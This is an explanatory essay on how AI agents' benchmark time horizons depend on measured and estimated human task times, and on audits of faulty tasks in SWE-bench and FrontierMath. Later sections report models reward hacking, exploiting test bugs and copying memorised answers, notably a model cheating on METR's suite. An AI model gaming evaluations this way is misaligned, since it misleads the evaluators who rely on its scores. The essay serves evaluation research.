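Few suites have complete human data because timing people on long tasks is expensive. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks lacked valid times from baseliners and relied on an expert's estimate. BRIDGE is a method meant to reduce human testing by inferring human times from AI models' results.

This method reverses METR's reasoning by estimating human times from models' results. Researchers first estimate each task's difficulty from which models solve it, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for whole benchmarks. Using the tasks that have human times, they then fit a line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time. For a new task, they can estimate the difficulty from models' results and read the human time off the line.

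Suppose tasks that take people 15 minutes have a difficulty of 2, and tasks that take four hours have a difficulty of 6. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so each point of difficulty corresponds to one doubling of completion time. A new task with a difficulty of 5 should take people about two hours, even if nobody has tried it.

BRIDGE still needs some human data. Like Epoch's index, its difficulty scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers need the human times of at least two tasks to convert difficulties into hours. In practice they need many more, because individual tasks lie well above or below the fitted line. They also need timed tasks across the whole range of lengths, because a line fitted to tasks of up to a day may not hold for tasks that take a month.

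The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a problem for this approach. Tasks that take people 3 minutes and 25 minutes can be almost equally difficult for agents, so a difficulty in that range doesn't show whether a new task would take a person closer to 3 minutes or 25. BRIDGE will also assign a very long human time to a five-minute task if a scoring bug makes it impossible, because every model fails it.

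BRIDGE's most basic limit is that it assumes a relationship between human time and difficulty, which evaluators would need to test in a new domain. On video tasks, for example, it could predict a human time for every task even though human time has little to do with whether agents succeed. Researchers can guard against this by timing people on a random sample of the new tasks and comparing the measured times with the predictions. That takes far less human work than timing every task, but people still have to finish any long tasks in the sample.

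## How accurate the human times are

A time horizon can only be as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. METR's times can be wrong because too few people attempted a task, because those people weren't typical, because METR left out failed attempts, or because nobody finished the task and a researcher had to estimate its length. If the times for all tasks are wrong by the same factor, the horizons change but the doubling time doesn't, while an error in only the long tasks changes both.

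### Too few people per task

METR's original suite had about three successful human attempts for each of the longer tasks, and people's times vary a lot. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR compared people who had finished the same task. It estimated that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, meaning the typical time for its baseliners. Averaging several people reduces the error. METR's figures for the spread imply the following for a task that truly takes four hours:

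| Basis for the task's length | 80% of results fall between |
|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 1.5 and 11 hours |
| Three successful attempts | 2.2 and 7.1 hours |
| Ten successful attempts | 2.9 and 5.5 hours |
| A researcher's estimate | 1 and 15 hours |

METR's time for a single task is therefore too unreliable to use on its own. Over a whole suite, though, the times that are too long partly offset those that are too short. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task length by a random factor based on the observed spread, and repeated this 10,000 times. The added noise had minimal impact on the results, according to a January note on the method's limitations by one of the paper's main authors (METR, 2026). According to the same note, using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the average times by about 25%.

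### Familiarity with the work

Someone who knows a codebase can fix a fault in it much faster than an equally skilled outsider. Kwa and colleagues measured this on real issues from one of METR's code repositories. They recorded how long the maintainers took, then gave some of the same issues to outside contractors from the pool of baseliners.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
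| Fixing a plot that failed to save | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| Changing the weights in a statistical calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
| Adding comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 |

The researchers put the gap at 5 to 18 times. A maintainer judged that the contractor's solution to the second issue still needed changes before anyone could use it, so the gap on that issue would probably be larger if the contractor had finished the job. The contractor on the third issue worked on a slightly different version.

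Three AI models also attempted the issues, and their results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. None of about 30 runs completed the task of adding comments, which would be very surprising for a five-minute task but is less so for one that takes an outsider an hour and a half. The models and contractors had different difficulties, though, as contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models could use the tools but handled the wider context of the code poorly.

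The contractor's time measures how hard the task is for a skilled newcomer, which is usually the agent's position too. The maintainer's time shows how much work the agent would save a team that already knows the code. At the ratios in the table, an issue that takes a contractor an hour would take a maintainer between 3 and 11 minutes. A company that reads a one-hour horizon as an hour of its own engineers' time could considerably overestimate how much time the agent would save.

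Four issues from one repository can't establish a general ratio. METR designed the tasks in its main suite to need little background knowledge, so the gap there should be smaller, but it doesn't disappear. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a network connection. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead varies between tasks, some short tasks take people longer without being harder. That could partly explain why difficulty for agents barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

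Skill can bias the times in the other direction. METR expects top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be faster than its baseliners, so a horizon based on those engineers' times would be shorter.

### Failed attempts

METR calculates the length of a task from successful attempts only. Suppose four people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in four, and the other two run out of time. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours. If the other two would have needed 10 and 20 hours, the geometric mean for all four would be 6.3 hours.

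Evaluators usually can't know how long the unsuccessful people would have needed, but they know that each needed more than eight hours. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for incomplete durations, can use that information. Even if the two people had finished right at the limit, the geometric mean would have been 4.8 hours.

Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, which makes agents look less capable. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. If so, METR may also be underestimating how fast agents improve.

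METR left failed attempts out of its human times for two reasons. Measuring how people's chance of success rises with time would have taken far more attempts, and many failures seemed to have nothing to do with how long the task takes. Some people lacked the expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason. METR's payment scheme also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or abandon a hard task, because they could expect to earn more on another one. If someone quits after ten minutes, that shows only that the task takes longer than ten minutes. Whether to count failures depends on why people failed, which METR only partly knows.

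### Estimated times

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 task suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. Researchers estimated the rest. The article *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives this as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally.

METR's researchers base their estimates partly on informal trial runs and on similar tasks that people have completed. When METR checked this method on tasks it had estimated first and then timed, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. This figure may be too optimistic for the longest tasks, because the check can only include tasks that somebody finished.

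When a suite has many more short tasks than long ones, the tasks with the longest estimates tend to be overestimated. Suppose 40 tasks truly take four hours and four truly take sixteen. If 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, about one in ten of the four-hour tasks, or four tasks, will get an estimate of sixteen hours or more. About two of the sixteen-hour tasks will too. The suite then appears to have six tasks of sixteen hours or more, but four of them really take four hours. METR thinks it has overestimated most of its longest tasks for this reason, which would make the strongest agents' time horizons too long.

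Estimates can also be wrong by different factors for short and long tasks. SWE-bench Verified sorts its bug reports into bands by the estimated time an engineer would need to fix them. Kwa and colleagues timed baseliners on six of these tasks. The four tasks from the band below 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two from the band of one to four hours both took between two and three hours, so those estimates were about right.

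This mismatch probably explains much of the unusually fast trend on SWE-bench Verified, though its tasks also differ from METR's. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rose about 60-fold on SWE-bench Verified, from 50 seconds to 51 minutes, compared with about sixfold on METR's own tasks, from 6.4 to 39 minutes.

Language models can also estimate human times. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, has no measured human times because its developer couldn't afford to pay people to solve them. Instead, he asked four language models how long a typical AI researcher would need, without AI help, to reach each of five scores on 17 tasks. Their answers sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. For three tasks, he had made his own guesses before seeing the answers, and the models' estimates were three to eight times as long as his.

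The human times for WeirdML are guesses, whether they come from models or from the developer. With the models' estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours, and horizons double every 4.8 months. After the developer rescaled those estimates to match his own guesses, the horizons were three to eight times shorter, but the doubling time rose only to 5.7 months.

WeirdML's estimated hours can be checked without timing people. If they measure difficulty well, a model should have about the same horizon whether the pass mark is low or high. GPT-5 had shorter horizons at high pass marks. Either the estimates are wrong, or an hour of work towards a high score is harder for a model than an hour towards a low one. Only timing people can show which explanation is right.

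### How far the errors change METR's results

In a November 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data. METR's original analysis treats each task's length as exactly known. ErnestScribbler accounted for the uncertainty from the small number of attempts, the failures and the estimates, and calculated how it affected the horizons and doubling times.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
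|---|---|
| Including the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals become 14% wider |
| Counting failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| A systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

The doubling time, by contrast, barely changed. The 14% is small because the intervals were already very wide. The factor of 2.3 is a hypothetical error, not a measured one. It would arise if, for example, all the baseliners were unusually slow or unusually fast by the amount that one person typically differs from another. METR's own figures for the spread imply a similar factor of about 2.2.

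Stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks, which might change the measured doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for the data. Suppose a typical baseliner needs one hour for an easy task and sixteen for a hard one, a gap of four doublings. If people who are twice as fast do the hard task, METR records eight hours, and the gap shrinks to three doublings. An agent that takes a year to get from one task to the other would then seem to double its horizon every four months instead of every three. Leaving out failed attempts could have the same effect, because only the strongest people finish the hardest tasks.

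METR's March 2026 note covers the formula and the choice of tasks as well as the human times. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was therefore the most sensitive to these choices.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Assume it passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Correct for random errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
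| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for random errors and use only private tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Better results on short tasks can reduce the 50% horizon. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the best fit is a shallower curve, which can reach 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced the failures with successes, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

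To correct for errors in the task lengths, METR added more random error, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to no error. The method is rough, and METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% in the best models' horizons. A simpler test, which counted every task above eight hours as eight hours, reduced recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

The result for private tasks has little to do with human times. Opus 4.6 did very well on RE-Bench, whose tasks are public, and leaving out a handful of such tasks cut its time horizon by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis, and most reasonable alternative analyses gave results within its published confidence intervals.

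METR's note didn't correct for failed human attempts, which would lengthen the horizon, whereas correcting for noise shortens it. Raising the noise-corrected 7 hours 38 minutes by 28% to 47% gives about 10 to 11 hours, close to the published figure. The two corrections come from separate analyses, so combining them this way may not be accurate. But either one alone could easily make METR's horizons look clearly too long or clearly too short.

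### Witkin's criticism of the sample and the pay

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times are too poor to support the benchmark at all. METR recruited the HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. The full HCAST project had 140 people and 563 attempts. Witkin calculates that only about three completion times per task remained after METR chose its tasks and dropped the failed attempts. He considers it unscientific to generalize from so few people in one social network to all software engineers, let alone all humans.

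He also objects to the pay. Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they made more money if they took longer. Those who completed a task successfully also received a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time baseliners spent on it. The fastest person received another bonus of the full hourly rate times that average.

The bonuses weaken the second objection. At $75 an hour, on a task that takes four hours on average, a person who stretches the work by an hour earns $75 more. But finishing first earns a $300 bonus, so stalling for an hour pays only if it lowers the chance of winning by less than 25 percentage points. Someone with no hope of finishing first might still stall. METR reviewed screen and audio recordings to prevent cheating, though a reviewer could hardly tell slow work from careful work. Kwa and colleagues were more worried that the scheme encouraged people to give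 up early.

METR accepts much of what Witkin says about the sample. In its January note, METR concedes that tasks have few baselines, that most of the long ones have none, and that different conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. It defends the small sample by saying that timing people is extremely expensive and that the main result, the growth rate, doesn't require precise times. In its view, the important thing was to be consistent.

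Witkin is right that METR's data can't be used to estimate how long software engineers in general take. But unrepresentative or stalling baseliners would change the doubling time only if the bias differed between short and long tasks, so his stronger claim, that badly compromised times would compromise the entire benchmark, doesn't necessarily hold for the trend.

METR's defenders also point out that horizons have grown exponentially in other domains. Witkin replies, on the website of Transformer, which published his article, that many of the human times in those comparisons are annotators' guesses, so the same errors could affect every comparison. The SWE-bench Verified result supports him, since guessed times probably did distort the trend there. Agreement between benchmarks with guessed times is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independently timed ones.

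### Comparing agents with people's own success rates

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues instead that METR makes agents look too weak by requiring a 50% success rate on tasks of every length, even though people's success rate also falls as tasks get longer. It proposes measuring the longest task length at which an agent is still more reliable than METR's baseliners. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours but was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. On this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months on METR's measure over the same period.

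The idea behind the proposal is good. If skilled people succeed at a task only 30% of the time, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time is doing well, even though the task is beyond the agent's 50% horizon.

METR gives the comparison little weight because it doesn't trust the human success rates. When Kwa and colleagues applied their formula to the human baseliners, they got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so the researchers would have expected a horizon of about eight hours. They think the result is artificially low, again because some people gave up or lacked the right expertise. An agent can therefore beat this baseline without being more capable than a motivated expert.

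The new measure also becomes unstable when an agent's curve is nearly as shallow as people's. The baseliners' 1.5-hour horizon and their 22% predicted success rate at sixteen hours imply a slope of about 0.37. For an invented agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, the point where people overtake it depends almost entirely on its slope:

| Agent's slope | Task length at which people become more reliable |
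|---|---|
| 0.60 | 35 hours |
| 0.45 | about 1,300 hours |
| 0.40 | about 14 million hours |
| 0.37 | never |

Real data has produced a result like this. A later post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. The proposal's author acknowledges that the current horizons are very sensitive to the human baselines and that METR needs better ones. But he says that a stronger baseline would only move the projected date of human-level reliability from early to late 2026, and that his main point was to warn against treating METR's fixed success rates as a marker of human-level ability. METR's data support that warning better than they support the dates, which depend on how reliable people are at tasks much longer than any they attempted.

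### Why trends are more reliable than levels

Kwa and colleagues compared how errors in the horizon and in the doubling time affect a forecast. With a horizon of 39 minutes for o1 and a doubling time of 218 days, they forecast that agents would reach a horizon of one working month in about 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, agents would need one more doubling, which would add 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would add another 4.8 years.

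Errors in the human times have little effect on the long-run doubling time. METR's longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. A factor-of-two error in the times for the longest tasks would add or remove one doubling and change the estimated pace by about 8%.

The recent trend covers a much smaller range, so the same error matters more. If the long tasks take half as long as METR thinks, the doubling time of 3.4 months from o1 to Opus 4.6 becomes 4.4 months. If they take twice as long, it becomes 2.7 months. METR's January note credits Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, with pointing out that errors in the times for long tasks could lead it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

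Some acceleration probably did happen, though its size is much less certain. If horizons were still doubling every seven months, Opus 4.6's true horizon would be about 2.7 hours, and METR would have overstated it more than fourfold. That horizon is outside METR's confidence interval, and the error would be much larger than the corrections in its March note.

Statements about a single model need more caution. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the January note leaves open whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but according to the note there is little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

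Better human times would improve these figures more than they would improve forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

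## How human attempts expose faulty tasks

Human completion times can show that something is wrong with a task, even when they are too imprecise to establish how long it takes. If two engineers finish a task in fifteen minutes that was estimated to take two hours, evaluators should find out how they did it before correcting the estimate.

A valid task can't be passed without the ability it is meant to test, and Zhu and colleagues add that an agent with that ability should be able to solve it. A task is therefore invalid if a shortcut lets an agent pass without the ability, or if a missing file makes an agent fail despite having it. They treat scoring separately, as *outcome validity*, which requires the scorer to pass an attempt if and only if it really succeeded. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they examined, seven had faulty tasks and seven had faulty scoring.

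Evaluators test a task by having a skilled person attempt it with the same instructions, files and tools as the agent. If she finishes by the intended route and the scorer passes her work, the task is possible and the scorer accepts at least one correct solution. Her success doesn't rule out a shortcut she didn't notice. A failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be broken or she may lack the skill. Evaluators therefore learn more from a record of how she worked than from whether she passed.

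### Quality-check runs

METR's *Quality Assurance* contains instructions for outsiders writing tasks for its bounty programme, which METR has since paused. METR warns that the first version of a task often has bugs, such as missing files or a loophole in the rules. It prefers to find them by having a person attempt the task with the resources an agent would have. The tester can't be the task's author or know anything about the solution beyond the prompt, and should have at least a few years' programming experience if the task involves programming. Testers log their progress about every 30 minutes and save versions of their code, which helps METR judge the task's difficulty and check that the scoring is sensible.

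Quality-check runs are a poor measure of how long an unaided person needs for a task, because METR encouraged testers to use AI to finish faster, as long as they recorded which tools they used. Using AI doesn't stop testers from finding problems such as a missing file. But METR also uses quality-check times for some tasks that lack reliable human baselines, so some of those task lengths may be too short. Task authors and testers could also split the bounty however they liked, which may have given testers a reason to want a task accepted.

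For tasks that take too long to test in full, METR allowed an expedited run. The tester reads the instructions, explores the files, notes anything confusing and outlines an approach. The task's author can provide hints or partial solutions, and the tester estimates how long the whole task would take. An expedited run should catch a file that is missing at the start, but it could easily miss a fault that appears on the third day of work.

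Task authors could skip the full run if they had evidence that a task was fair, such as when it came from a homework assignment they had completed. They still had to test the scoring, ideally with a wrong answer, a partly correct one and the best one they had. Testing wrong and partly correct answers can reveal a scorer that is too lenient, which an ordinary human attempt won't do if the person submits correct work.

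The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires developers to show only that a frontier model or a person can complete at least one sample of the evaluation, or at least one per category if the evaluation has several. One success is evidence that the environment starts and the scorer can award a pass, but weak evidence about the other tasks.

### Warning signs and their causes

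| Warning sign | Likely fault | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No skilled person finishes | Broken environment or missing information | The task is very hard, or the people had the wrong expertise |
| People finish far faster than expected | A shortcut or a leaked answer | The designer overestimated the task |
| Times vary widely | Unclear instructions | People differ in speed |
| The scorer rejects work that seems correct | Faulty scoring | The work contains an error that nobody noticed |
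| Agents succeed where people struggle | Memorised answers | The work suits machines |
| Agents fail where people succeed | An interface problem | The agents lack the ability |

Recordings of human attempts help evaluators tell whether people failed because the task is broken or because it is hard. To prevent cheating, Kwa and colleagues recorded people as they worked, and these recordings can also show where people get stuck. If three people all stop at a database that won't load, the environment is probably broken, but if they stop at different points, the task may just be hard.

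Widely varying times are the weakest sign of a faulty task, because people's times differ a lot even on sound tasks. With the spread that METR measured, the times of two people who both complete a task would differ by a factor of three or more in about a third of pairs, and by a factor of ten or more in roughly one pair in twenty. Unclear instructions are a more likely explanation if the recordings show people rereading the prompt or building different things.

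A scorer that rejects correct work is easier to diagnose, because someone can compare the work with the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task involving a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests require a new function with a name that the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another case, the original programmer had fixed three faults in one change, and the tests check all three even though the task description covers only one.

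Agents and people can perform differently on a task even when the task isn't faulty. Bercovich (2026), who has reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench, notes in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that a language model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days. He also describes GPT-5 opening files in nano, a text editor made for people, and getting stuck in its interactive screen. A person using nano for the same task wouldn't have noticed a problem.

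When an agent produces details that the task doesn't give, memorisation is the likely cause. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's private reasoning mentioned that setting and roughly which later version of the software introduced it.

### A worked example

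Suppose a shop's program adds up sales in several currencies and gets the totals wrong. The task is to correct the program, and the scorer checks its totals for March. The designer estimates this will take two hours. Two engineers finish in 15 minutes, and a third takes six hours.

The geometric mean of these times is 43 minutes. That is within a factor of three of the estimate, so someone who saw only this mean might well keep the task unchanged.

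Recordings show that the two fast engineers both opened a folder of old test results, copied the correct March totals into the program and passed without correcting the calculation. The designer deletes the folder and changes the scorer to run the program on a different month, whose totals appear nowhere in the task.

The third engineer never opened that folder. The instructions referred to a file of exchange rates that the designer had forgotten to include. The engineer searched for it, gave up, and spent most of the day working out the rates from old invoices. The designer then added the file.

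The first three engineers now know the task, so two new ones test the repaired version. They take 100 and 150 minutes, with a geometric mean of about two hours. An agent attempts each version ten times:

| Version of the task | Human time | Agent's passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43 minutes | 7 of 10 |
| Old results deleted | 6 hours | 1 of 10 |
| Old results deleted and exchange rates added | 2 hours | 5 of 10 |

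In the original version, the agent copied the March totals in six of its seven successful runs and worked out the exchange rates in the seventh. After both repairs, its score is 20 points lower, but it can now pass only by correcting the calculation. If the designer had watched only the fast engineers and deleted the folder, the agent would have scored 10% on what looked like a six-hour task.

In a suite of 100 equally weighted tasks, repairing this one would lower the agent's total by only 0.2 percentage points, but repairing thirty with similar faults would lower it by six points.

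### Repairs for Time Horizon 1.1

METR had to repair its own suite for Time Horizon 1.1, removing 15 of the original 170 tasks and updating 53, which together make up 40% of the suite. Of the updated tasks, it changed only the definition of 27, only the human time of 13, and both for the other 13.

METR's announcement gives general reasons without naming the tasks. Some descriptions were confusing, some scoring functions had errors, and some tasks were easy to reward-hack, meaning an agent could get the points without doing the work. The announcement doesn't explain how METR found these faults, so we can't tell how many were found through human attempts.

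The repairs' effect on the results is also unclear, because METR added 73 tasks at the same time. GPT-5's time horizon was 55% longer on the new suite, while the horizon of one GPT-4 version was 57% shorter. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs.

If even 2% of the remaining tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 98%. METR notes that its method could then give every model a 99% time horizon of zero.

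### Difficulty from the problem and from the environment

A task can be solvable and correctly scored but still be hard for the wrong reason. Bercovich argues that difficulty should come from the problem, not the environment. He contrasts a task that takes 30 minutes because the agent has to think with one that takes 30 minutes because a program is compiling. If evaluators record only the total time, the two look equally hard. METR told its quality testers to stop the timer while a long-running program blocked their progress, which excludes this waiting from the recorded time.

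His own favourite task had both kinds of difficulty. The agent had to install Windows XP on a simulated computer with nobody there to click through the installer, so it had to work out in advance how to answer every prompt that might appear. That is a real engineering problem. But the installation itself took 30 to 60 minutes, so Terminal-Bench left the task out.

Another source of environmental difficulty is a memory or computing limit that the instructions don't mention. Bercovich also warns about *clerical difficulty*, where an agent solves the problem but fails because, for example, it put a dollar sign in a field that should contain a plain number.

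Hidden knowledge is harder for designers to notice. A designer who planted a fault knows where it is, so their solution may go straight to the repair without any step that would reveal the cause. Bercovich looks for this when he reviews solutions. A human tester who isn't the author is another check, because they have to find the cause from the information in the task.

Whether an awkward format or a slow machine makes a task invalid depends on what the suite is meant to test. Both are part of ordinary engineering work, which may be a reason to keep them. Bercovich agrees that models should get formatting right, but says Terminal-Bench is meant to test a different ability. Failing an agent for the dollar sign could be reasonable in a test of data entry, but not in a test of debugging.

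### Audits of three well-known suites

Recent audits show that faults can be common even in suites that experts built or checked. Experts and AI models found these faults by reviewing the problems, not by timing people on them.

| Suite | What the auditors examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 didn't solve consistently | 59.4% of the 138 flawed |
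| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, which an automated filter had flagged | About 30% of all 731 broken |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | Errors in 42% |

OpenAI ran o3 64 times on the SWE-bench Verified problems and picked those it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of these, and another team checked every issue they raised. In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected other correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

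The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole suite, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. At least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, are flawed. If no model could solve any of those 82 without having seen the answer, the highest score possible without having seen any answers would be about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

Looking only at failures also misses tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass them. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct solution.

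To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. Attempting the problems might have exposed some of the faults that this review missed. For example, an engineer whose working solution failed because of a function's name would probably have reported the fault. But solving a problem takes longer than reviewing it, and nobody has compared the two methods on this suite.

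OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that suite too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. After an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the suite. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The other 445 tasks didn't get this closer review, so the true number could be higher.

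The best models passed 80.3% of these tasks, but only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so about ten points of that score must have come from broken ones. Lenient tests probably explain some of those points, since the engineers considered them the main fault in 9.4% of the suite. Copying may explain more of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the suite because some models took solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

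FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that models can use Python to work on. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked them, the final figure was 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

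Wrong official answers could have made every model's score too low. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after the corrections, all the scores rose and the ranking of the models stayed similar, which fits this explanation. A mathematician who attempted a faulty problem could have noticed that the official answer was wrong. But a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so testing every problem this way would have been very expensive.

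### What human runs miss

Human attempts can't show whether a model has memorised a task. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short excerpt from one problem description, the model reproduced the exact fix from the project's history. An engineer working on that problem would have found nothing wrong with it. A successful human attempt also doesn't guarantee that a task will stay solvable. A task that relies on a live website may work for a human tester in March and be impossible for an agent in June, so Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when the suite is released.

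Shortcuts that only agents find are a bigger problem. A tester who has agreed to work honestly and knows someone will review the recording has little reason to look for ways to fool the scorer. An agent may try methods that would never occur to a tester, and it gets many attempts. Bercovich cites an audit of five public terminal-agent suites in which more than 15% of tasks were open to reward hacking.

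To find such shortcuts before release, Bercovich recommends a run in which the prompt gives the agent information about the tests and tells it to hack the task. If the agent succeeds, the task needs repair. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) used a pilot study to find shortcuts in its research tasks, then changed the rules to close them. It also uses a second agent, checked against human judgement, to look for cheating in every run. The paper names the lack of a human baseline as its benchmark's main gap, so its results don't show how well a researcher would do on the same tasks.

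Cheating can matter more to a result than anything the human times could explain. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task doesn't allow. The model's 50% time horizon depends on how METR treats those runs:

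| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not published |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap is about a year and a half of progress.

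Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the same tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with an ability the tasks aren't supposed to test. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

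Only five months earlier, METR had removed or rewritten tasks that were easy to reward-hack, so repairs made for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. METR now uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating in each model's runs, and several people review the flagged runs. It can only rescore the cheating it detects, so even the 11.3-hour figure could include some successes that came from cheating.

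## Whether benchmark hours carry over to real work

To infer from an agent's eight-hour time horizon that it can take over jobs that fill a working day, one must assume that benchmark tasks resemble those jobs, that a 50% success rate is good enough to be useful, that people can notice the failures with little effort, and that the agent costs less than the person. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that readers were already overlooking these assumptions and treating METR's trend as a forecast of when AI could replace most workers.

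### How benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work

Kwa and colleagues list several systematic differences between METR's tasks and real ones, and Witkin uses their list against the benchmark:

- A program scores every task, so the agent has to produce a definite answer in a set format. This leaves out most work that depends on someone's judgement of quality.
- The agent doesn't work with colleagues or against competitors.
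- Few tasks require the agent to use a scarce resource sparingly.
- Few tasks punish a mistake, so the agent can usually try something else.

METR also chose tasks that need little background knowledge, while an employee draws on years of experience with the product and its customers. Lee adds that work tasks are often connected to other tasks, that what needs doing may be unclear, and that people may disagree about whether somebody did the job well.

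Suppose a company wants its website to load faster, and the programming might take an hour either in a benchmark or at the company. The benchmark might give the agent a copy of the code and pass the agent if the page loads within a second. At the company, someone may first have to discover that the delay comes from an advertising script that the marketing department refuses to remove, and a careless change could take the site down for every customer.

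To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 properties that make work "messy", such as irreversible mistakes or an unclear goal. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. That is some reason to think the trend carries over to real work better than the horizons themselves do. However, even the messiest tasks had no more than half of the 16 properties, so the comparison is between clean tasks and slightly messy ones.

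### METR's tests of judgement

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that depend on judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's employees didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

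Designing an evaluation and scoring an argument both test abilities that ordinary benchmarks mostly miss. A designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how an agent might cheat. A scorer has to tell good reasoning from bad when no program can check the conclusion.

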